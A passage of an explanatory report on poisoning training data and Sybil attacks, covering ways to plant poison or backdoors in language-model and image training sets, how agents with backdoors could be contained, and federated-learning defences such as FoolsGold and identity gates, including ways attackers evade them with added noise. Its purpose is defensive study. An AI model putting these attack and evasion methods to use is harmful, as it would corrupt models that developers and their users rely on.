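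This transfer through number lists works only if the two models start out the same, but the effect of adding clean data is more general. A small image classifier trained with 500 digits that had a white patch and the false label "7" learned to respond to the patch on the kinds of digit that were poisoned. It called only 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds a 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the poisoned kinds to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

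Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so training can link German to either. It mostly picks the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model predicts that the student will show a fraction

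$$\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

of the behaviour when it sees the trigger. Here $q$ is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1, and the constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With $n_p=5{,}000$, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the fraction is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 very similar examples. With unrelated clean data it stays at 3%. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the match with their experiment is not a test of the theory.

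Apart from the image classifier, the experiments cover only further training of two small language models, and similar clean data have weakened poison in other studies. Still, the experiments reveal a problem for defences like Reject On Negative Impact, because a batch of examples that has no effect on its own may be dangerous in combination with the rest of the training set.

### Getting poison into web data

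An attacker who can't access a developer's computers can still change what the developer downloads. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of links to 400 million captioned images, which each developer has to download from the original websites. If a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and put up different images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that this *split-view* attack could poison 0.01% of the data set, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60.

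Attackers can also target Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which publishes regular snapshots of its text. A false edit made just before a snapshot can enter training data even if an editor removes it minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

Graf and colleagues studied a route that covers far more of the web: public comment sections. They estimated how likely a comment is to reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

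- 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had a comment system.
- 71.9% of comments survived the conversion from a web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts on random pages. An attacker who chose only pages with comment systems would succeed on about 4% of them, and would need only about 6,300 attempts. These estimates come from simulations, because posting real poison would have been unethical. They also assume that the attacker can post freely, but many sites require an account or check comments first. Online advertisements didn't work as a way to insert poison, because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from pages.

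The Poison Fountain campaign, which became public in January 2026, asks website owners to poison AI training data by feeding AI companies' crawlers text and code with subtle errors. It aims to make models worse in general rather than to plant a trigger, so Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to its chances. Halder and colleagues' results suggest that the poisoned material would have to make up a substantial share of the training data after developers had filtered it and blocked sites they knew were taking part.

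### Filtering and robust statistics

Many filters examine the numbers that a partly trained model computes internally for each example. Examples with the same trigger often produce similar internal patterns, so they may form a group separate from clean examples with the same label. However, the poison also distorts the statistics that the filter uses to decide what is normal. Suppose 90 clean examples have scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ten poisoned ones score 10. The mean of all 100 is 1 and their standard deviation is about 3.1, so a filter that removes anything more than three standard deviations from the mean keeps all the poison. If the filter instead uses the median and estimates the standard deviation from the spread of the middle half, the poisoned scores are more than eight standard deviations from the median, and the filter removes them.

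Such robust statistics help when there is enough poison to distort the averages, but a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions may not form a visible group. *GradSentry* (2026) points out that filters that compare examples with each other need enough data of each kind. It instead judges each example separately by the gradient it produces.

In the best reported results, *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images paired with text, caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples across many attacks and wrongly removed 5.4% of clean ones. The next best filter caught 46.9% and removed 23% of clean data. If filters for web text matched these catch rates, an attacker who needed 250 documents to survive would have to plant about 470 at the next best filter's rate and 16,000 at TraceGuard's. Even an excellent filter makes the attack harder rather than impossible. The filtering results come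 from TraceGuard's developers, and in one test the filter wrongly removed as much as 16% of clean data.

Text filters have further limits. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that one method looks for words that are unusually common under one label, so it works only on labelled data. Another defence requires the developer to know what behaviour the attacker wants. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and other inconspicuous poison.

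Rewriting web text with another language model is an alternative to deleting it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. Rewriting could therefore stop the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but a false rule described in prose might well survive.

### Checking where data come from

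A developer can avoid some poison by recording where data came from and checking whether it has changed. To defend against a split-view attack, the publisher of a list of images can include a *hash* of each image, a short code calculated from its contents. A developer who downloads a different image gets a different code and can discard the image. The check also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized, and it doesn't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

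Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. For a large language model, this means giving up a lot of data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training collection, while 97% come from general web crawls. Trusted sources can also host untrusted text, such as reader comments under newspaper articles.

### Guarantees from separate models

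Filters aren't guaranteed to catch a new attack. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. It divides the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. The content of each example determines which part it goes into, so an attacker can't move honest examples to other parts by adding new ones.

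Each added example can affect only one model. Suppose nine models vote on an e-mail, and seven call it legitimate while two call it spam. Two poisoned messages can change at most two votes, which leaves a majority of five to four. Three could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe against

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

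added examples. Changing an existing example can count as two, because it removes the example from one part and may add it to another.

This guarantee covers focused attacks and backdoors as well as attacks on overall accuracy, but each model has less data. To withstand the ten dictionary messages among 1,000, the filter would need at least 21 models even if they all agreed, and each would learn from only about 48 messages. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 language models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, but only against nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are harder to classify.

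Voting is also hard to apply to a language model's output. Hundreds of models may write hundreds of different but equally good answers, so there may be no majority answer for the guarantee to cover.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Some defences try to stop a model from learning the poison already in its training data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on models often learning a simple trigger faster than a real task. It picks out the examples whose loss falls unusually quickly early in training, then trains the model to forget them. Easy clean examples can also have low losses, so later methods try to separate them more carefully from the poison.

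A developer can also examine the finished model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests an audit of models that had learned poisoned instructions. When the auditor knew which task the attacker had targeted, the audit detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run. It did better with strong backdoors, detecting 45 to 49 of the 53 that worked at least 60% of the time. With the smallest amount of poison, it detected only 11 or 12 of 36. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. An audit like this may find many effective backdoors, but passing it doesn't show that a model is safe.

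If an agent might still have a backdoor, its operator can limit the agent's actions. Hu and colleagues suggest isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, restricting it to a list of approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Such controls could block their attack without anyone knowing the trigger, because the attack always ends with the agent downloading and running a program. Controls on commands would help much less against a backdoor that made a coding agent write subtle security flaws into otherwise useful software. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a backdoor.

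## What happens when fake identities and poisoned data enter shared training?

Fake identities can give attackers a majority, and no robust aggregation rule works when most participants lie. Checking identities prevents this when the participants are known institutions, but a verified participant can still train on false data. In some systems, false data can do as much harm as forged gradients. The harm from either in practice depends largely on what share of the participants an attacker can control.

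### How open registration defeats the guarantee

A robust rule limits the error in each round only if there are at most $b$ Byzantine workers, where the server chooses $b$ in advance. If anyone can join, the attacker chooses how many there are. Suppose $h$ honest phones take part and an attacker registers $s$ more. Even if the server knows $s$ and plans for it, the smallest possible robustness coefficient, $b/(n-2b)$, becomes

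$$\frac{s}{h-s} .$$

With 100 honest phones, the coefficient is 0.11 for ten fakes, 1 for 50 and 9 for 90. With 100 fakes, no guarantee is possible. A server set up to handle ten fakes also has no guarantee if there are 50.

A few Sybils may be enough to poison a shared model when participants' data differ. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a model on the MNIST digits with ten honest clients that each held images of one digit. The server averaged the clients' updates. One Sybil with 1s labelled as 7s made the model misread 36% of 1s as 7s, and two Sybils raised this to 96%. The two Sybils were only a sixth of the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client with correctly labelled 1s.

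An attacker may not need extra identities. Servers often weight each update by the number of training examples the client reports, and a client can lie about that number. A client that falsely reports a hundred times as many examples as an ordinary client gets as much weight as a hundred ordinary clients.

### FoolsGold: looking for updates that are too similar

Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence that doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. Sybils with a common goal should send updates that point in similar directions, while honest clients with different data should not. FoolsGold therefore reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar.

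The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far to get a history $H_i$. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every two histories, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Each client's initial weight depends on its closest match:

$$\alpha_i=1-\max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(H_i,H_j) .$$

The server divides all the weights by the largest one, then replaces each weight with

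$$\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+\frac12 ,$$

setting negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. A client whose rescaled weight is below about 0.38 has no influence on the model, and one above about 0.62 has full influence.

Suppose the Sybils' histories have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 to anyone. Sybils get an initial weight of 0.01 and a final weight of 0, while honest clients get an initial weight of 0.8 and a final weight of 1. Adding more Sybils doesn't help the attacker, because each one still closely matches another.

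An honest client may resemble a Sybil by chance. To avoid punishing it, the server lowers its similarity score with another client if that other client has an even closer match elsewhere. If an honest client's closest match is a Sybil at 0.5, and that Sybil matches another Sybil at 0.99, the server reduces the honest client's score from 0.5 to about 0.25.

In the 2018 tests, FoolsGold stopped 990 Sybils from training a model they shared with ten honest clients to classify 1s as 7s. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients, even though it was given their exact number. FoolsGold, which detects attackers by the similarity of their updates, did worst against a single attacker, so Fung and colleagues suggested combining it with Multi-Krum.

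Two Sybils can try to evade FoolsGold by adding a random vector to one update and subtracting it from the other, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. This worked when the server gave all of the model's parameters equal weight in comparing updates. It failed when the server gave more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output, because the attacker had hidden the noise in unimportant ones.

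An attacker can also have each Sybil send poisoned updates only when its history isn't too similar to the others'. Fung and colleagues estimated that, with a very strict limit on similarity, this would take at least ten Sybils for each honest client with opposing data, which is little protection if identities cost a few cents each.

### A test on hospital records

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared defences on the task of predicting which patients would die in hospital. They used 546,028 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database that covers one hospital system. About 2% of these admissions ended in death.

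Ten simulated hospitals, which differed widely, each held a share of the records. In one division, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions and death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%. They trained a small neural network together for 50 rounds. From round 10, an attacker added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants.

Tertulino and colleagues measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients the wrong way round. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874 and the median 0.893.

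In the simplest attack, all the Sybils sent the same random vector. With plain averaging, the AUC fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. Using the median kept the AUC at 0.892 with five Sybils, but it fell to 0.5 with ten. FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even when 60% of the participants were Sybils, because it gave their identical vectors no weight.

The attacker then added independent noise to each Sybil's vector. With the strongest noise, the expected similarity between two Sybils fell from 1 to 0.5. The honest hospitals were now more similar to each other than the Sybils were, because the hospitals were all learning to predict the same thing. For example, if honest hospitals had a similarity of 0.9, their initial weight would be 0.1 and the Sybils' would be 0.5, and their final weights would be 0 and 1, respectively. In the experiment with five Sybils, the Sybils' share of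 the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. The AUC fell to 0.464.

In a third attack, the Sybils trained normally on real patient records but with the outcomes reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals. With ten Sybils and ten honest hospitals, the AUC was as follows:

| Defence | Identical vectors | Slight noise | Strong noise | Reversed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
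| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | Failed (0.464 with only five Sybils) | 0.892 |

Each defence failed against at least one attack, so an attacker who knows which defence a server uses can choose an attack that defeats it. Adding noise to the Sybils' updates hides them from FoolsGold but makes them easier for Krum to reject, because Krum favours updates that are close together. A server that combined the two defences might withstand more of these attacks, but Tertulino and colleagues didn't test this.

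The result is also a little unfair to FoolsGold. The study tested a version without the extra weight on influential parameters that Fung and colleagues had added to counter noise, though that weighting might not have helped, because this attacker added noise to every parameter. More importantly, this attacker only wanted to ruin the model, whereas Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for Sybils that try to cause a particular error, such as reading 1s as 7s. Too much noise would weaken that kind of attack.

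### Admitting only known hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues' own defence checks who sent each update and doesn't inspect its content. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, checks each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for it. A blockchain program keeps a list of authorised hospitals. In each round, a hospital records a hash of its update on the blockchain and sends the update itself to the server. The server uses only updates that match a hash from an authorised hospital.

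This identity gate rejected all 15,785 hashes that Sybils tried to record. With 60% Sybils, the AUC stayed at 0.873, almost the same as without an attack. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the gate achieves this by design, since updates that the server discards can't affect the model. The experiment mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule. If an issuer carelessly certified fictitious hospitals, the gate would let Sybils in.

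A server that checked ordinary digital certificates would keep Sybils out just as well without a blockchain, at almost no cost. The blockchain adds a shared record that the hospitals can audit, which is useful if they don't trust whoever runs the server. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that each round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a network built on top of it.

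The gate doesn't stop an authorised hospital from poisoning its own data. When the largest hospital reversed its patients' recorded outcomes, the average AUC over three runs fell to 0.746, and in one run it was 0.480. When the two largest hospitals did so, the average AUC fell to 0.411. Using the median of the admitted updates instead of their average kept the AUC at about 0.89 in both cases. The median depends on an honest majority, which the gate preserves by excluding Sybils.

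However, these attacks were fairly easy for the median to withstand, because only one or two hospitals were dishonest and they didn't tailor their updates to the defence. Real hospitals also record diagnoses in their own ways, so their data may differ in ways that splitting one hospital system's records doesn't reproduce. Such differences would make the median less accurate.

### Making influence cost computing time

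No licensing board can vouch for volunteers who lend their computers to train a model. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for such projects. There is no trusted server, and all the volunteers train on the same public data. Everyone knows which examples each volunteer should use in each step, so anyone can repeat another volunteer's calculation. The checks work as follows:

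1. Each volunteer publishes a hash of their gradient before the group combines the gradients.
2. A random draw that nobody can predict or control then picks one or more validators, and assigns each of them a volunteer to check.
3. The validator recalculates that volunteer's gradient and reports any mismatch.
4. The other volunteers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused if the report is correct, and the validator if it is false.

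With 16 machines, nine of them honest, and one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker is $\frac{9}{16}\times\frac{1}{16}$, or about 3.5% per step. This is enough to catch attackers because the protocol limits how far one gradient can move the model, so they have to cheat repeatedly to do much harm. In tests with a small image classifier, the honest machines usually removed all seven attackers within 150 steps. With two validators per step, the model recovered from every attack that Gorbunov and colleagues tried.

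A banned attacker could return under a new name, so newcomers start on probation. The group checks a newcomer's gradients but doesn't use them until validators have approved a certain number. After that, the newcomer must keep publishing hashes, and the group bans anyone who misses one or publishes a false one.

Under this protocol, each identity must continuously do a full share of the computing work, so an attacker with one graphics card can't maintain a thousand identities. This is much stricter than requiring people to solve a puzzle once, when they register. Prime Intellect, a company that organises open training projects, used a related check in 2025 to train its language model INTELLECT-2. Untrusted machines generated text for the training, and the company's software verified that they had run the correct model.

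Gorbunov and colleagues call their rule for newcomers a heuristic, because their proofs cover only a fixed group of attackers. The rule also can't stop someone who can rent more computing power than all the honest volunteers have. Because validators need access to the training data, hospitals couldn't use the protocol for private records.

Recalculating gradients doesn't reveal poison in the public data either. If the data contain web pages that plant a backdoor, every honest volunteer will correctly calculate the gradients that build that backdoor into the model.

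### Spotting Sybils without a central server

Some systems have neither public data nor a central server. In *decentralised learning*, each participant trains a model on their own data, sends it to a few neighbours in a network, and combines the neighbours' models with their own. This takes much less work than using a FoolsGold server, which would have to compare about 50 million pairs of histories in every round for 10,000 clients.

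But each participant now sees only a few models. An attacker can connect one Sybil to each honest participant, so that none of them has two similar neighbours to compare.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to this setting. In its system, SybilWall, participants also pass information through the network at random, so they can use more than their own neighbours' models. In tests on four data sets, SybilWall resisted Sybils better than defences designed for federated learning. Attackers with fewer Sybils were more successful, so creating extra identities no longer helped them.

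Under SybilWall, an attacker can still create any number of identities, but has to find updates for them that serve the same goal without resembling each other. Adding noise, which defeated FoolsGold in the hospital study, is one way to make updates look different. Werthenbach and Pouwelse considered only Sybils that train on false data, not ones that alter their updates afterwards, so their results don't show how well SybilWall would work against added noise.

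### Can false data do as much harm as forged gradients?

The hospital study suggests that false data can be harder to stop than arbitrary messages. A simple defence called *norm clipping* shrinks unusually large updates to a typical size. It kept the AUC at 0.880 when ten Sybils sent random vectors, which were much larger than honest updates. When the ten Sybils instead trained normally on records with reversed outcomes, their updates were ordinary in size and the AUC fell to 0.202.

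The theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues goes further: in some personalised systems, false data can match any forged-gradient attack that settles to a limit.

Training such a system adjusts the global model $\rho$ and each user's local model $\theta_n$, which learns from that user's data $D_n$, to minimise

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n,D_n)+\lambda\sum_n\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2 ,$$

where the first sum measures how badly the local models fit their users' data and the second keeps them close to the global model. The gradient that user $n$ sends is $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$. Each user therefore pulls the global model towards their own, and pulls harder the further apart the two models are.

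Suppose $\lambda=\tfrac12$, each model is a single number, and ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0. An attacker who wants the global model to be 1 can turn a gradient attack into false data:

1. At $\rho=1$, the ten honest gradients add up to 10, so the attacker needs a gradient of $-10$ to keep the global model there.
2. A local model of 11 produces this gradient, because $1-11=-10$.
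3. The attacker makes up questions, answers them as a model of 11 would, and submits enough answers for the system to learn a local model close to 11.

The global model then settles near 1, the average of ten 0s and one 11. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's data, because it can work out the sum of the honest gradients from the global model's last change.

An attacker can corrupt a shared model with little data. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest users, who each had 6,000 images. An attacker with 2,000 false examples taught the global model to read 0s as 1s, 1s as 2s, and so on. A simple check would have caught these examples because they contained pixel values that no real image could have. An attack with valid pixel values also worked but needed far more examples.

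The proof can cover the last layer of a deep network if the rest of the network stays fixed, but it doesn't cover the whole network. Farhadkhani and colleagues successfully attacked the last layer of a network that classifies small photographs.

The theorem also means that limits on what any defence can achieve against forged gradients apply to false data. With $F$ attackers among $N$ users, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest users' average will be less than

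$$\frac{F}{N-F}$$

times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With two attackers among ten users, this is a quarter of the disagreement. If half the users are attackers, no such guarantee is possible at all. Collecting more honest data, verifying every calculation or making users sign their data doesn't remove this error. An identity gate therefore can't remove it either, because a verified hospital can sign false records.

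The equivalence also helps defenders, because limiting one kind of attack limits the other. If the penalty uses the distance between the models instead of its square, no user can pull with a force greater than $\lambda$. One attacker then can't outweigh ten honest users who agree, whether the attacker forges gradients or data. In the MNIST experiment, the gradient attack failed against this penalty.

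### How many attackers are realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2022 paper by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, is much more reassuring. It examines federated learning as companies run it, with a very large number of clients, of which an attacker controls only a small share. Under those conditions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple defences that add little overhead made training highly robust. They concentrated on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

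Farhadkhani and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to the claim that forged gradients are an unrealistic threat, but both papers can be right. The theorem shows that false data can match forged gradients, not that either will succeed against a system that limits each participant's influence. In the MNIST experiment, the attacker was one of only 11 participants, and the successful attacks were made under a penalty that didn't limit each participant's influence.

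Suppose ten million phones train a keyboard, an attacker has hijacked 1,000 of them, and the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each round. About one round in ten will include a hijacked phone. If the server clips large updates, that phone contributes at most about a thousandth of the round's change to the model. In a group of ten hospitals, one dishonest hospital takes part in every round and supplies about a tenth of each change, or more if the hospital is large.

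Whether attackers remain a small share of participants depends on how the server admits people. To make up a tenth of the participants in the keyboard project, an attacker would need about 1.1 million fake phones. If the server accepted any account with a verified US phone number, the fake phones would cost $0.26 each, or about $290,000 in total. If the server could check that each participant was a real phone, the attacker would have to buy or hijack about 1.1 million devices.

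A tiny share of attackers can be enough to corrupt what a shared model learns about anything few honest participants have data on. If only 50 people use a certain word, the 1,000 hijacked phones outnumber them 20 to one, and the keyboard could learn something false about that word with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.
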